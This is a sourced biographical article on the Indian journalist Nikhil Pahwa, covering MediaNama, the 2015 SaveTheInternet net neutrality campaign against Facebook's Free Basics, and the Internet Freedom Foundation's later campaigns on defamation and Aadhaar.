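# Nikhil Pahwa: technology journalist, founder of MediaNama and internet policy campaigner

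## From ContentSutra to MediaNama, 2006 to 2014

Nikhil Pahwa (born 1981) is an Indian journalist who writes about the internet business and the laws that shape it. In June 2008 he founded MediaNama, a publication on digital business and technology policy, which he still edits. He is best known for leading SaveTheInternet, a 2015 volunteer campaign that asked Indians to write to the telecom regulator in support of net neutrality. The regulator later prohibited the pricing behind Free Basics, Facebook's free package of selected websites. In 2016 he and other volunteers from the campaign founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights organisation.

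The regulator, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), oversees the country's phone and internet companies. Before TRAI makes a rule or sends the government a recommendation, it usually publishes a consultation paper with questions that anyone may answer in writing. People may then rebut each other's answers in a second round. The process can take a year or more and then start again. TRAI published a paper on media ownership in 2013, made its recommendations in 2014 and was asking for comments again in 2022, according to Newslaundry's *TRAI seeks views on need to monitor cross media ownership* (2022).

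Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block or favour particular sites and services, or charge different prices for them. A phone company that charges extra for internet calls violates it. The debate in 2015 was over whether offering free access to only some sites also violates it. By then, Pahwa had been writing about the industry for nine years.

### ContentSutra and the sale of its parent

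In July 2015, Pahwa described his early career to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about the news business (Welsh, 2015, *Are you a Western news company looking to expand to India?*). He said his first job was with Rafat Ali, the founder of paidContent, an American site on the business of digital media. He joined paidContent's Indian sister site, ContentSutra, in 2006. Ali made him editor after about six months, and he ran the site for about a year and a half. The CV on Pahwa's website lists him simply as "Editor" for the whole of 2006 to 2008.

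According to Columbia Journalism Review (2011), the parent site's editors aimed for one-third analysis, one-third breaking news and one-third aggregation of other people's reporting. They wrote for a narrow readership of people building digital companies and the lone "digital person" in an older media firm who had to explain the technology to everyone else. These readers wanted news of acquisitions and startup funding. MediaNama would later be quite similar to the parent site.

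Pahwa launched MediaNama on 27 June 2008. Two weeks later, on 11 July, Guardian News & Media, the British newspaper publisher, announced its purchase of ContentNext, the company behind paidContent and ContentSutra. Short biographies of Pahwa tend to blur this sequence. The one from Publishing Next, a publishing conference, calls him the former editor of ContentSutra, part of a network "which was bought by the Guardian Media Group", and readers could easily assume he was still its editor at the time.

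The two companies did not disclose the terms, according to domain-b's *UK's Guardian News & Media buys American online content company ContentNext* (2008). Roizen (2008), in *PaidContent bought for $30 million*, cited a report by the technology journalist Kara Swisher that put the price above $30 million, including an earnout, which a buyer pays later if the business meets its targets. The Indian trade press also reported the $30 million figure, and exchange4media's *UK's Guardian News & Media acquires ContentNext Media for $30 million* (2008) listed ContentSutra among the sites sold.

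Pahwa told Welsh he left because he "felt there was a need to do much more" than paidContent's brief covered, an explanation that does not involve the Guardian. The dates are consistent with this, but they don't show whether he knew a sale was coming. In October 2008 TechCrunch, an American technology site, reported that ContentSutra was struggling under its new owner. By then Pahwa, its former editor, had been competing with it for three months, so the change of owner may not have been the only cause.

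Ali left ContentNext in May 2010. When the Guardian put the company up for sale in November 2011, socalTECH (2011) still listed ContentSutra among ContentNext's titles. GigaOm, another technology publisher, bought the network. Pahwa describes ContentSutra as defunct in *About / Contact*.

### How MediaNama worked

Pahwa applied the paidContent method at MediaNama, but he wanted to cover "everything digital" rather than only digital content, as Ali's sites did. Within a few years, MediaNama was covering telecom, payments, online commerce, classified advertising and gaming as well as media. Publishing Next lists MediaNama's readers as company executives, policy specialists, entrepreneurs and investors.

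Pahwa told Welsh that MediaNama published news with analysis and a point of view. Its reporters worked from documents they collected, reported on data, and were, in his words, "fairly opinionated". Its stated purpose was to help India's digital economy grow while staying "open, fair, and competitive". Pahwa's model was The Economist, while Welsh described MediaNama as one part TechCrunch and two parts Business Insider, with a healthy dose of policy.

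MediaNama's coverage of TRAI's 2014 recommendations on media ownership is a fair example of its work with documents. MediaNama's *The Lowdown* explained how the regulator defined control over a media company. TRAI had borrowed its shareholding threshold from the Companies Act 2013 and counted stakes that an owner held through relatives and subsidiaries. It had also added control through loans and other debt, which MediaNama traced to comments submitted during the consultation. Executives and investors in media companies would have had to understand this definition. The large newspaper and television groups, otherwise the obvious places to read about it, were the businesses that TRAI was proposing to restrict.

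MediaNama also responded to consultations, which trade publications normally only report on. Pahwa listed this among MediaNama's ordinary activities, alongside news and analysis, so the publication had a declared position in some of the proceedings it covered.

Rajesh Jain, a Mumbai entrepreneur and a friendly reader of Pahwa's work since the ContentSutra days, praised his ideas and his knowledge of several industries. In *Medianama*, Jain (2011) called the site a "must-see daily site", but wrote that it could gain influence on government if more people in the industry contributed to it. By December 2012 Pahwa had a name in his small field, and that month the magazine India Today put him on a list of 37 "Indians of Tomorrow" under the age of 35.

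### The economics of a small publication

Pahwa talked about the business side at some length in the 2015 interview. The figures that follow are his own, from that year.

Pahwa said most online publications he had seen in India were losing money. They had rich backers or hoped to attract investors, so they chased scale and paid for talent accordingly. MediaNama, he said, had always put profit ahead of size, and a publication could survive in India if it kept expenses low. He gave no revenue or profit figures to show how well this strategy had worked.

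Low costs mattered partly because advertisers typically paid about 150 days after a campaign ended. In the meantime, a publication had to cover five months of salaries and have someone chase the invoice. A small company living on its own income had to plan around this delay, which one with investors' money in the bank could absorb.

There was also little advertising to compete for. Google took about 85% of the online advertising market, by Pahwa's estimate. It passed some of that on to publishers through AdSense, its service for placing advertisements on other people's sites. Most publishers relied on AdSense for part of their income, but Google set the terms. The Times of India group bargained for better rates by selling advertising aimed at Indian readers of foreign titles such as Gizmodo and ZDNet, which gave advertisers a much larger audience than any one site could. It also owned ET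 Tech, which Pahwa named as a direct competitor. Outside funding for online news was scarce, except from philanthropists.

His last complaint was about paid news, sponsored material that a publication runs as news without telling the reader. He said a "large amount of money" went to publications that did this, leaving only the remainder for outlets that refused. Pahwa had an interest in making the charge because he was competing for the same advertisers, but many others made it too, and MediaNama had been reporting on the subject since its first weeks.

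### Paid news

One of the practices at issue was the "private treaty", in which Bennett, Coleman and Company, publisher of the Times of India, took shares in other companies in exchange for advertising space. The company denied that its partners also got more favourable coverage. Critics thought a newspaper that part-owned hundreds of businesses could hardly report on them freely.

In July 2008, when MediaNama was at most five weeks old, it published an interview with S. Sivakumar, a senior figure at Bennett, Coleman. He said the company had between 175 and 200 private treaty clients, with an average deal of 15 to 20 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). Two members of the Press Council of India, the statutory watchdog for newspapers, used those numbers in *Paid News*, a draft report for the Council (Guha Thakurta and Reddy, 2010). They multiplied the low figures together and the high figures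 together to get a total of roughly 2,600 to 4,000 crore rupees. Sivakumar's on-the-record figures implied a much larger scheme than the report's other figure, an estimated 1,500 crore rupees across 140 companies at the end of 2007.

Some Council members objected that the draft named particular media houses, and the Council decided not to forward it, according to Newswatch's *Read the "censored" report on "paid news" in the Indian media* (2010). The text appeared on the Council's website only after India's Central Information Commission ordered its release in September 2011. According to a disclaimer on the Press Council of India's *Sub-Committee Report*, the Council never accepted the report and used it only for information.

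Parliament's Standing Committee on Information Technology, a panel of members from both houses, also took up paid news in 2010 and asked the public for views. Pahwa sent a memorandum, which the committee's report, *Issues Related to Paid News* (2013), quotes. He proposed that any sponsored television show carry the words "THIS SHOW IS AN ADVERTISEMENT" at the top centre of the screen for its whole duration, in lettering the same size as the channel's news ticker. He also proposed that the law treat every advertorial as an advertisement and hold the advertiser directly responsible for its claims.

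Pahwa's point about the size of lettering addressed a real problem. Other witnesses told the committee that publications and channels labelled sponsored items in print so small that nobody noticed. When the committee put the witnesses' suggestions to the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, the ministry replied that channels could mark sponsored programmes "advertisement" at a fixed place on the screen with adequate contrast. This was close to Pahwa's proposal, without the rule on size. The state broadcaster and the chairman of the Centre for Media Studies had asked for something similar, so the argument was only partly his.

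Pahwa gave the committee written evidence, but it is less clear whether he ever testified in person on paid news. He says in *About* that he has deposed before this committee on paid news, net neutrality and social media regulation. The minutes of 24 October 2011 show that he came to Parliament to testify on paid news, but the earlier witnesses overran. The chairman called him in and told him that the committee would hear him on a later date, to which he "readily agreed". The committee printed minutes of five more sittings with its report, up to the one in April 2013 at which it adopted the text. He does not appear as a witness in any of them, so the claim that he deposed on paid news rests on his word.

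The committee accused the ministry of "failing to discharge its responsibility", according to The Hindu's *I&B Ministry has done little to curb paid news* (2013). It also wanted the law to require media companies to disclose their private treaties, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Issues related to paid news*. Two years later, Pahwa still described paid news to Welsh as a routine part of the market.

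### Section 66A

Section 66A of the Information Technology Act made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to send online messages that were "grossly offensive" or emails meant to cause "annoyance or inconvenience". In 2012 police in Palghar, Maharashtra, arrested two young women over a Facebook post that criticised the shutdown of Mumbai for a politician's funeral. The outcry led to a challenge in the Supreme Court, which struck the section down on 24 March 2015 as vague and as an unconstitutional limit on free speech.

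Pahwa's part in this has been exaggerated. Waging Nonviolence's *How India saved the Internet*, an admiring account of the net neutrality fight from the following year, credits the victory to "Pahwa and a group of activists" and mentions several years of litigation. The court papers do not support this. Frontline, an Indian news magazine, named all ten petitioners after the judgment, and neither Pahwa nor MediaNama was among them. The petitioners included the law student Shreya Singhal, after whom the case is named, the People's Union for Civil Liberties, the writer Taslima Nasrin, the review site Mouthshut.com and an industry group, the Internet and Mobile Association of India. The hearing record for 25 February 2015 in the Supreme Court of India's *Shreya Singhal versus U.O.I* (2015) also shows ten petitions. It lists a few further applicants only under their lawyers' names, so it is slightly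 incomplete, but nothing connects Pahwa to any of them.

Reports from that week indicate that he was not part of the case. Global Voices (2015) described him as an independent journalist and the founder of MediaNama, and quoted him welcoming the ruling and arguing that the right to offend is part of free speech. Saxena (2015), in *I dare you, I double dare you*, credited Pranesh Prakash of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group in Bengaluru, with raising public awareness, and identified the lawyers Apar Gupta and Karuna Nundy as representatives of the People's Union for Civil Liberties.

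Pahwa is linked to the case through Gupta, whom Waging Nonviolence describes as someone he had worked with on it. The hearing record confirms that Gupta was among the Union's counsel, but no court document records what Pahwa contributed. Pahwa claims a smaller role than his admirers give him. His CV lists the Information Technology Act under "Advocacy", from 2011 to 2015, and does not mention litigation. Most likely, he campaigned and commented against the section for some years and helped a lawyer who was fighting it in court.

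Within days of the judgment, TRAI published a consultation paper that put Pahwa, as he later said, "in a state of panic". He telephoned Gupta, a lawyer he had already worked with.

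## The SaveTheInternet campaign and the ruling against Free Basics

TRAI's paper alarmed Pahwa because of its treatment of zero rating, which lets customers use chosen sites or apps without using up their data allowance. According to Waging Nonviolence, the paper asked when and how phone companies might do this, as if it were inevitable. Pahwa had opposed one such scheme since the previous October.

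That scheme was Facebook's Internet.org, renamed Free Basics in 2015. Customers of a partner phone company could open Facebook and a short list of other sites without paying for data. The phone company covered the cost, hoping that people who tried the internet would then buy a data plan. According to Gulf News' *Inside story of Facebook’s biggest setback*, a republished Guardian article, there were 36 bookmarked sites besides Facebook, with one weather app and one search engine, Bing. Facebook chose the sites, and its own was the only social network. Narayan and Shrivastava (2016) noted in *Facebook’s Fight to Be Free* that Gmail, YouTube and Twitter were missing.

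Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, came to India in October 2014 to promote the plan. Pahwa attended his press conference in New Delhi and wrote the next day that when Zuckerberg spoke of internet for all, he meant "essentially Facebook for all", plus a few non-profit services included for appearances. His main objection concerned competition, because the package would include some businesses, such as the job site Babajob, while users would have to pay for data to visit any rival job site. The scheme would therefore subsidise the firms that Facebook picked, which Pahwa argued violated net neutrality.

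MediaNama had few readers outside the telecom industry, but Facebook noticed it. In January 2015 the company invited Pahwa to meet Ankhi Das, its head of public policy in India, and Kevin Martin, a former chairman of the American telecom regulator who was consulting for Facebook. Pahwa treated the conversation as off the record and told the Guardian's reporter only that Facebook seemed to be "trying to understand how much I knew about Internet.org". Internet.org went live in February with Reliance, India's fourth-largest phone company.

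### A million emails

The Indian campaign for net neutrality began with users of the Reddit India forum, not with Pahwa. In December 2014 the phone company Airtel announced an extra charge for internet calls on services such as Skype. The users' discussion of the charge led to a website, netneutrality.in, which went up on 25 December. Airtel backed down and TRAI agreed to hold a consultation, as the volunteers recounted on SaveTheInternet.in.

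TRAI's 118-page paper, published on 27 March 2015, asked 20 questions about "over-the-top" (OTT) services, the industry's name for apps such as WhatsApp that run over a phone company's internet connection. Usually only companies and specialists would have answered. Pahwa believed TRAI leaned towards the phone companies and could easily disregard policy papers from people like him. "What they can't ignore is people," he wrote to a friend.

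Pahwa turned to his contacts for help. Apar Gupta and another lawyer, Raman Chima, drafted answers to all 20 questions in TRAI's paper. Amba Kak, a lawyer who had studied zero rating for her master's thesis at Oxford, joined them on policy. Kiran Jonnalagadda, the founder of the technology events company HasGeek, took charge of the website, which Karthik Balakrishnan helped to design and build. Volunteers also wrote a short version of the paper and answered the public's questions about it in an open Google document. By late April the campaign had more than 50 volunteers, most of whom had never met, and had spent less than 1,000 rupees (about $16).

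The website was mainly built to get a long, technical answer into an email. Balakrishnan (2015), in *How we ran #SaveTheInternet for free*, explained that the developers wanted each email to come from the sender's own account, because using their own server would have cost money and the campaign could not have proved that the senders were real. Their first design put the whole answer into a link that opened a new email, but the text was too long for a link. The next one copied the text automatically using Flash, which did not work on phones. In the version that worked, the visitor copied the answer, clicked a link that opened an email addressed to TRAI, and pasted the text in. The site picked the answer at random from several versions, and visitors could rewrite it, even to disagree with the campaign.

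The site opened on 11 April alongside a nine-minute video by All India Bakchod (AIB), a comedy group with a large young following. Pahwa had recruited the group because of the comedian John Oliver, whose viewers had sent the US regulator so many comments on net neutrality that its website crashed. Pahwa told the Times of India, in an article republished by the Internet Democracy Project, that he was hoping for about 15,000 emails. About 100,000 arrived within two days, according to Subramanian's *By The People*, an academic study of the campaign. On 23 April, the volunteers announced that the total had passed one million in *Over One Million Submissions to TRAI in 12 Days*, published on SaveTheInternet.in.

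That figure is reliable. The volunteers had counted the emails on which senders copied them, but Rediff's *Net Neutrality* (2015) reported after the deadline that TRAI's own total was also over a million. The regulator had just posted the comments online with the senders' names and email addresses, which angered many of them. HuffPost India (2015) found from the published emails that the volume rose sharply on 11 April, the day the site and the video appeared.

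Companies reacted before the deadline. The online retailer Flipkart pulled out of Airtel's new zero-rating scheme, Airtel Zero, and the travel site Cleartrip left Internet.org. Several others soon followed.

### Facebook's campaign and the second consultation

The million emails did not bring a ruling. In the summer, the Department of Telecommunications released a report that the campaigners read as favouring zero rating and licences for internet calls. They asked supporters to write in again, this time on a government website, with a new AIB video and seven ready-made answers on Reddit, according to The Wire's *Final Call for Copy-Pasting Your Protests Against TRAI* (2015).

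By the end of the year TRAI had a new chairman, R.S. Sharma, and wanted to settle the matter quickly. On 9 December 2015 it published a much narrower paper with four questions. The main one was whether phone companies should be allowed to charge different prices for data depending on the website or app. The paper did not mention Facebook, but TRAI had Reliance put Free Basics on hold while it decided.

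Facebook responded to the consultation by campaigning for public support for Free Basics. Indian users who logged in saw a warning that Free Basics "could be banned in a matter of weeks", with a button that sent TRAI an email. Many users complained that Facebook told their friends they had written to the regulator when they had only lingered on the page. The company also bought billboards and daily full-page newspaper advertisements. Gulf News reported that the business daily Mint had put the cost at more than £30 million. Zuckerberg defended Free Basics in the Times of India two days before the original deadline of 30 December, and Pahwa replied in the same newspaper. Facebook said that 16 million people had written to TRAI in support.

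The standard message from Facebook's supporters backed "digital equality" and answered none of the four questions. "Consultation papers are not opinion polls," Sharma told The Hindu. TRAI moved the deadline to 7 January, partly to get usable answers, and Sharma said it would email people to ask for their reasons, according to Governance Now's *TRAI receives 18.72 lakh responses on net neutrality*. But most of Facebook's supporters had left only a mobile number. SaveTheInternet's supporters had written from their own accounts and had already answered the questions, so the extra clicks in Balakrishnan's design proved useful. On 18 January TRAI accused Facebook of running a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", as quoted in *Indian regulator slams Facebook in row over free Internet* (2016).

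Published counts of comments on this consultation vary widely. TRAI's *Comments received from the stakeholders towards the Consultation Paper* (2016) gives the most complete breakdown, with a total of about 2.4 million.

| Route | Comments | TRAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| supportfreebasics.in | over 1.35 million | identical templates, with only a mobile number for each sender |
| facebookmail.com | about 544,000 | mostly support for Free Basics, without answers to the questions |
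| Forums such as Save the Internet | about 484,000 | mostly templates, but most answer the questions |

Most of the lower totals are from earlier counts. The 1.83 million in Quartz's *The lawyers, techies, and comedians who fought Facebook* covers responses up to 1 January. When TRAI extended the deadline, it reported more than 1.8 million responses, of which about 1.43 million backed "a specific product". In the explanatory memorandum to its ruling, TRAI gave no total for individuals but listed responses from 15 phone and internet companies, 8 of their associations and 42 other organisations. It added that most individuals had not addressed the questions, which is consistent with its earlier breakdown.

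Facebook's figure of 16 million is more than eight times the roughly 1.9 million that TRAI counted through the two Facebook routes. Waging Nonviolence wrote that TRAI "only accepted" 1.6 million of them, which matches none of the regulator's own figures. Pahwa had set out to win by outnumbering the other side, but in this round, even on TRAI's count, Facebook's side outnumbered SaveTheInternet's by nearly four to one.

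### The ruling

On 8 February 2016 TRAI prohibited phone companies from charging different prices for data according to its content. TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* also barred them from getting round the ban through refunds or deals with third parties. The penalty was 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million. TRAI made exceptions for emergency services, for grave public emergencies and for closed networks that do not use the internet. Companies could still give data away, as long as customers could use it anywhere online. Free Basics could not meet that condition, so the ruling ended it in India.

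TRAI noted that data passes through many networks on its way to a user, and that the user's phone company runs only the last of them. If that company could set prices by content, TRAI reasoned, others along the route might do the same, and the internet would no longer be open. TRAI also worried about people coming online for the first time, because a phone company that chose their websites would shape what they knew of the world.

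The United States and the European Union judged such schemes case by case. TRAI considered the same approach but rejected it, citing the Stanford law professor Barbara van Schewick. It reasoned that companies would not know in advance what was legal, investigations would be slow and costly, and firms with money for lawyers would have an advantage over startups and users.

The ban covered only prices. TRAI issued broader recommendations in November 2017, and the government approved them in July 2018. With some exceptions, these rules also stop providers from blocking or slowing content or giving some of it preferential speeds.

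### Who deserves the credit

Pahwa contributed most by recruiting people. He "essentially used all the contacts that he had", Jonnalagadda told Quartz. He brought in AIB and Mishi Choudhary, who ran the Software Freedom Law Center and later lobbied members of parliament. Probably no one else would have brought lawyers, developers and comedians together within two weeks. He also wanted supporters to edit their answers, to "give ownership of the campaign to the people".

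Other people did most of the remaining work. The Reddit users had made net neutrality a public issue three months before Pahwa's phone calls, and their protest helped bring about the consultation, though the Internet Freedom Foundation's *SaveTheInternet.in* notes that the phone companies had asked for one too. The lawyers wrote the answers, the developers made them easy to send, and AIB supplied the audience. Members of the Free Software Movement of India, a separate network, held about 30 protests, one of them outside Facebook's office in Hyderabad. Subramanian calls the movement "leaderless", which understates Pahwa's role a little, though Pahwa himself has called it "a collective effort".

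Subramanian argues that the regulator, TRAI, had meant to allow different prices for different content until the public outcry forced it to reverse. This goes further than the evidence, because TRAI only asked questions in its March 2015 paper. Still, TRAI took zero rating for granted in that paper and banned it outright less than a year later, with a million emails in between, and the campaign probably influenced the decision considerably. The other obvious explanation is TRAI's new chairman. Gulf News credits him with ending months of delay, and a person involved in the deliberations said that Facebook "did not figure much" in them. By January 2016 the officials had already taken a position and were working out the details.

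Pahwa's 2025 CV gives the campaign "over 2 million participants". The campaign's announcement and the Internet Freedom Foundation, which he co-founded, both give over one million. The larger number may be a count of unique visitors to the website, which volunteers put at more than 2 million by 21 April 2015. Adding TRAI's 484,000 from the second consultation to the first million gives only about 1.5 million, and presumably counts many people twice.

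### The case against the campaign

Facebook's best argument was that some internet is better than none. Zuckerberg asked who could possibly be against free basic services when most Indians were offline. The company said that about 40% of users started paying for a data plan within a month, so the free package led people to the rest of the internet. Neha Dharia, an analyst at the consulting firm Ovum, thought Free Basics "a bit extreme" but told Narayan and Shrivastava that people needed some incentive to get online and that India should look for a middle path.

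The campaigners replied that Facebook would not release the details behind the 40%, so nobody could check it. Kak asked whether people who could not read would get much from a service that might leave out images and video. Jonnalagadda pointed to a scheme in Bangladesh in which users watched an advertisement and received data they could use on any site. Pahwa called Free Basics "a land grab" and said that India's internet would grow with or without Facebook. TRAI also questioned how a free sample would enable people to pay for data if they were offline because they could not afford it.

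Pahwa was right about the growth in internet use. India had about 375 million internet users at the start of 2016 and more than 560 million by the end of 2019, after a new phone company, Jio, had driven down the price of data. This growth does not show that Free Basics would have done harm, or that nobody lost out by waiting for access, but the lack of Free Basics did not keep the people it was meant for offline.

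The other complaint was that the campaign oversimplified the issue. The Wire reported that experts objected because the campaign asked people to oppose zero rating without defining the term. Singh and George (2015), in *For the Net by the Net*, argued that neutrality is a matter of degree and asked, for example, whether a tool for finding missing people after a disaster should be free to use. They also doubted that the campaign spoke for the millions of Indians without internet access. Pranesh Prakash of the Centre for Internet and Society saw possible benefits in some zero rating if phone companies competed effectively, but he still let the volunteers use the savetheinternet.in address, which he owned.

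The campaigners could point to the open document and the editable answers, and Prakash himself called SaveTheInternet "one of the better examples of engaged activism". The criticism still has some force. TRAI described the campaign's emails as nearly all alike, so few people can have edited them. TRAI did deal with some of the grey areas, and its exception for emergencies covers much of what Singh and George had in mind. The critics were right about who was speaking for whom. The campaign took place online and mostly in English, and the people Free Basics was meant for had little part in it on either side.

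### The 2023 revival

In July 2023 TRAI opened a consultation on whether to regulate communication apps and whether to let the authorities ban them selectively. The three big phone companies, Jio, Airtel and Vodafone Idea, used it to ask for a "network usage fee" from internet services, based on their traffic and number of users. Van Schewick, whose work TRAI had cited in 2016, was among the experts who warned that such a fee could violate net neutrality, according to Stanford CIS's *Save The Internet Slams COAI’s Attempt to Misdirect TRAI on Net Neutrality*.

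The Internet Freedom Foundation had already brought the website back once, in 2019, to collect reports of blocked sites. This time the campaign turned to company founders instead of the public. On 29 September it sent the regulator SaveTheInternet.in's *Joint letter from Indian Startups regarding TRAI’s paper* (2023), with 132 signatories, including Pahwa, Jonnalagadda and Vijay Shekhar Sharma of the payments company Paytm. The founders said they already paid for their own internet connections and that fees and licences would favour large multinationals, which could afford them. They quoted TRAI's 2016 reasoning at length. Pahwa had also written to TRAI on MediaNama's behalf, beginning his *Comments on the consultation paper* (2023) by asking it to reconsider the term "OTT services".

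The Cellular Operators Association of India (COAI), which represents phone companies, accused the campaign of spreading unfounded fears, according to Indian Broadcasting World's *COAI alleges falsehood in 'Save the Internet' campaign*. COAI said it had no intention of charging startups. The campaign answered that fees on anyone would eventually raise costs for others.

The campaign's side has so far got what it wanted on licensing. TRAI left communication apps out of the new system of telecom authorisations it recommended in 2024, and COAI complained about the omission, as reported in TelecomTalk's *COAI Unhappy with TRAI’s Recommendations on Framework for Service Authorisations*. The startups' letter was one of many submissions, so its effect is hard to judge. *Telcos vs OTT Players* (2026), an article in the Journal of Communications Finance, lists the fee among the policy choices India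 has yet to make.

Phone companies have found another way to charge more for some traffic, called network slicing. It divides a mobile network into separate lanes, so that an operator can sell a faster or more reliable one at a higher price. In August 2026 TRAI proposed rules to accommodate slicing if the operator first shows it has enough capacity, according to The Pioneer's *TRAI issues draft service quality norms, paving way for differential pricing* (2026). In October executives from Airtel and Vodafone asked for more flexibility, and Pahwa warned that treating customers differently could hinder innovation, according to Business Standard's *Telecom leaders call for net neutrality relook, flexibility in 5G slicing* (2026). The 2016 ban may not help him, because it applies to prices that depend on content, and an operator could sell a fast lane that carries every site alike.

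## The Internet Freedom Foundation and the mixing of journalism with advocacy

The volunteers behind SaveTheInternet came together in 2015 to answer a single consultation paper. On 15 August 2016, India's Independence Day, eight of them launched the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) to do similar work permanently. Its work covered free speech and privacy as well as net neutrality, and it planned to use litigation, policy work and public campaigns.

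### From campaign to organisation

Inc42's *Internet Freedom Foundation Seeks Donation To Grow Its Network Of Litigators* names the eight founders. Pahwa, Apar Gupta, Raman Chima, Kiran Jonnalagadda and Karthik Balakrishnan had been central to the 2015 campaign. The others were Rachita Taneja, Aravind Ravi Sulekha of the startup Scrollback, and Rohin Dharmakumar, who, like Pahwa, founded his own publication, the business news site The Ken.

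While he was setting up the foundation, Pahwa met Steve Anderson of OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group that had also grown out of a single campaign. Anderson described their plans in an admiring account, *There's a Lot to Learn From India's Internet Freedom Movement*, writing that both men wanted the public to help choose campaign strategy and policy positions.

Specialists wrote at least some of IFF's positions. When a government committee under the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna published a long white paper on data protection, IFF summarised it and explained how to respond, much as the volunteers had done with TRAI's paper. For its own submission, IFF adopted a text by more than twenty lawyers and legal academics, according to its *IFF urges Justice Srikrishna to uphold privacy*.

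Pahwa chaired IFF from 2016 to 2018. In his CV, he lists his duties as identifying the key issues, planning how to win public support, and building relationships and coalitions. This is believable because it is close to what he did in 2015, but IFF's statements from those years do not record who did what. In 2017 the foundation intervened in a Supreme Court case over WhatsApp's sharing of data with Facebook, and petitioned the prime minister to stop arbitrary internet shutdowns. Pahwa mentions neither in his CV, but lists two other campaigns from his time as chairman, one against criminal defamation and one for reform of Aadhaar, the national identity system.

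### Criminal defamation

Defamation was a crime in India, punishable by up to two years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the law in May 2016, leaving any change to Parliament. That September Tathagata Satpathy, an MP from the Biju Janata Dal, a regional party, started a campaign for a bill to change it. The net neutrality campaigners, whom he had supported the year before, backed him. Jayadevan (2016), in *MP who opposes weed ban, criminalisation of homosexuality*, reported that the campaign had also enlisted All India Bakchod, the comedy group whose video had made net neutrality popular.

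The bill would repeal the criminal offence and rewrite the civil law, under which people sue for damages. Internet Freedom Foundation's *IFF supports SpeechBill.in* explained why the civil law needed to change. Many people defended the criminal law because the civil courts were so slow that someone with a genuine injury could wait decades. Rich claimants could also demand hundreds or thousands of crores of rupees, which frightened people into silence whatever the verdict.

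Journalists' experience supported both parts. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *In India, online campaign seeks to free press* (2016) quoted Siddharth Varadarajan, a former editor of The Hindu, who still had three criminal cases pending over stories from 2012 and 2013. Convictions of journalists were rare, but defendants usually had to attend court in person, sometimes only to learn that the judge was away. The reporter Josy Joseph described a financial threat, which repealing the criminal offence would not have removed. In 2015 a large industrial group sent him and the Times of India a notice demanding 50 billion rupees (about $748 million) over reports on a power company's accounts. "The immediate impact was that the coverage ceased," he said.

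Fifty-four organisations backed the bill, including HarperCollins India and MediaNama itself, according to FactorDaily's *Bill that aims to protect free speech likely in Parliament today*. After disruptions in Parliament delayed it twice, Satpathy introduced it in March 2017. The exchange takes up only a few lines in the lower house's record, Lok Sabha's *Introduction of the Protection of Speech and Reputation Bill, 2016*. The house granted him leave to introduce the bill, a formality that did not commit it to anything.

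The bill never became law. It was a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an MP who is not a minister. The foundation had admitted at the start that no such bill had become law in four decades, but it hoped "at the very least" to start a discussion. Defamation remains a crime under Section 356 of India's new penal code, according to Drishti IAS, a coaching company for civil service candidates. In 2025, nine years after upholding the law, the Supreme Court remarked during a hearing that the "time has come to decriminalise all this", but no evidence links the remark to the campaign.

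Pahwa's share of the credit is small in any case. The bill was Satpathy's, and IFF said its members helped with outreach, legal drafting and technical support alongside many other volunteers.

### Aadhaar

Aadhaar gives each person who enrols a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. The government introduced it in 2009 as an optional way to claim welfare benefits, and the Supreme Court said in 2015 that nobody had to enrol. In March 2017 the government nevertheless made the number compulsory for filing income tax returns. Banks and phone companies soon pressed customers to link their accounts to it.

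In an interview that month with The Quint, an Indian news site, Pahwa said the tax rule violated the court's order (Maanvi, 2017, *Decoding the Aadhaar Debate*). He also argued that a common number would connect separate databases and expose people to hacking and government surveillance, and that journalists and opposition parties would be especially at risk.

Ashok Pal Singh, a former deputy head of the authority that runs Aadhaar, replied that its database held no record of where or why anyone used their number. This did not fully answer Pahwa's concern that other organisations could combine their own records. Sunil Abraham, who ran the Centre for Internet and Society, gave the example of a bank that knew all its customers' Aadhaar numbers and could match their accounts to other data. Singh's argument about convenience was stronger, because a single number that people could use for everything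 had obvious value to anyone claiming benefits.

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) joined the fight over Aadhaar late. More than a year after the foundation's launch, its *Aadhaar undermines informational privacy and data protection* acknowledged that other groups had long worked on the subject, some of them because people were losing rations and pensions. IFF limited itself to privacy and offered these groups its "tools, techniques and time".

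The main tool was again a website for sending ready-made emails. Speak For Me opened on 13 December 2017, with about 90 volunteers. Jonnalagadda was its main spokesman, and Scroll.in's *New website helps citizens register complaints about being forced to link Aadhaar* (2017) named Pahwa among the people who set it up. Visitors could email their MP, bank or phone company asking them not to make Aadhaar linking compulsory. DNA's *Speak For Me* reported that they could edit the message first and that it was available in Hindi, Tamil, Kannada and Malayalam as well as English. The net neutrality campaign had been mostly in English.

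Pahwa argued this time that Aadhaar would become a "kill switch" if every service depended on it, saying, "You can be disconnected by the government for no reason." The News Minute's *Have you been flooded with calls and text messages* (2017) describes a woman in Bengaluru who had lost her sight and her hands to leprosy. She could not provide fingerprints or iris scans, and nearly lost her pension before a newspaper took up her story. Her case gives Pahwa's argument some support, but it better illustrates the danger of depending on one system than the deliberate abuse he had in mind, because nobody had set out to disconnect her.

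The website had sent 4,281 emails by the next day, three quarters of them to MPs. Four months later the total to MPs was about 30,700, far below the million emails sent to TRAI in 2015. Part of the gap is probably because TRAI had asked for public responses and was due to make a decision, whereas the campaign was writing to MPs unprompted and first had to persuade one of them to raise the matter. Satpathy said he would request a debate.

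The government postponed the deadline for linking bank accounts on the day the website opened, too soon for the emails to have caused it. In March 2018 the Supreme Court suspended the deadlines until it could rule on Aadhaar as a whole. Its judgment that September ended compulsory linking for bank accounts and mobile phones, as Speak For Me had asked. The court kept the requirement for tax returns, which Pahwa had opposed in The Quint. Credit for the changes belongs mainly to the people who brought the court case, which began well before the website existed.

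### Departure in 2018

Pahwa's chairmanship ended in 2018, the year the foundation began to employ people. A job notice on Lawships, a legal jobs site, called the post of operations and development manager IFF's "first full-time role". Gupta, previously a partner in a law firm, became executive director. According to Inc42, Chima and Balakrishnan served as chair and co-chair of the trustees from 2018 to 2021, and Pahwa and Jonnalagadda were the only founders outside the new leadership and board.

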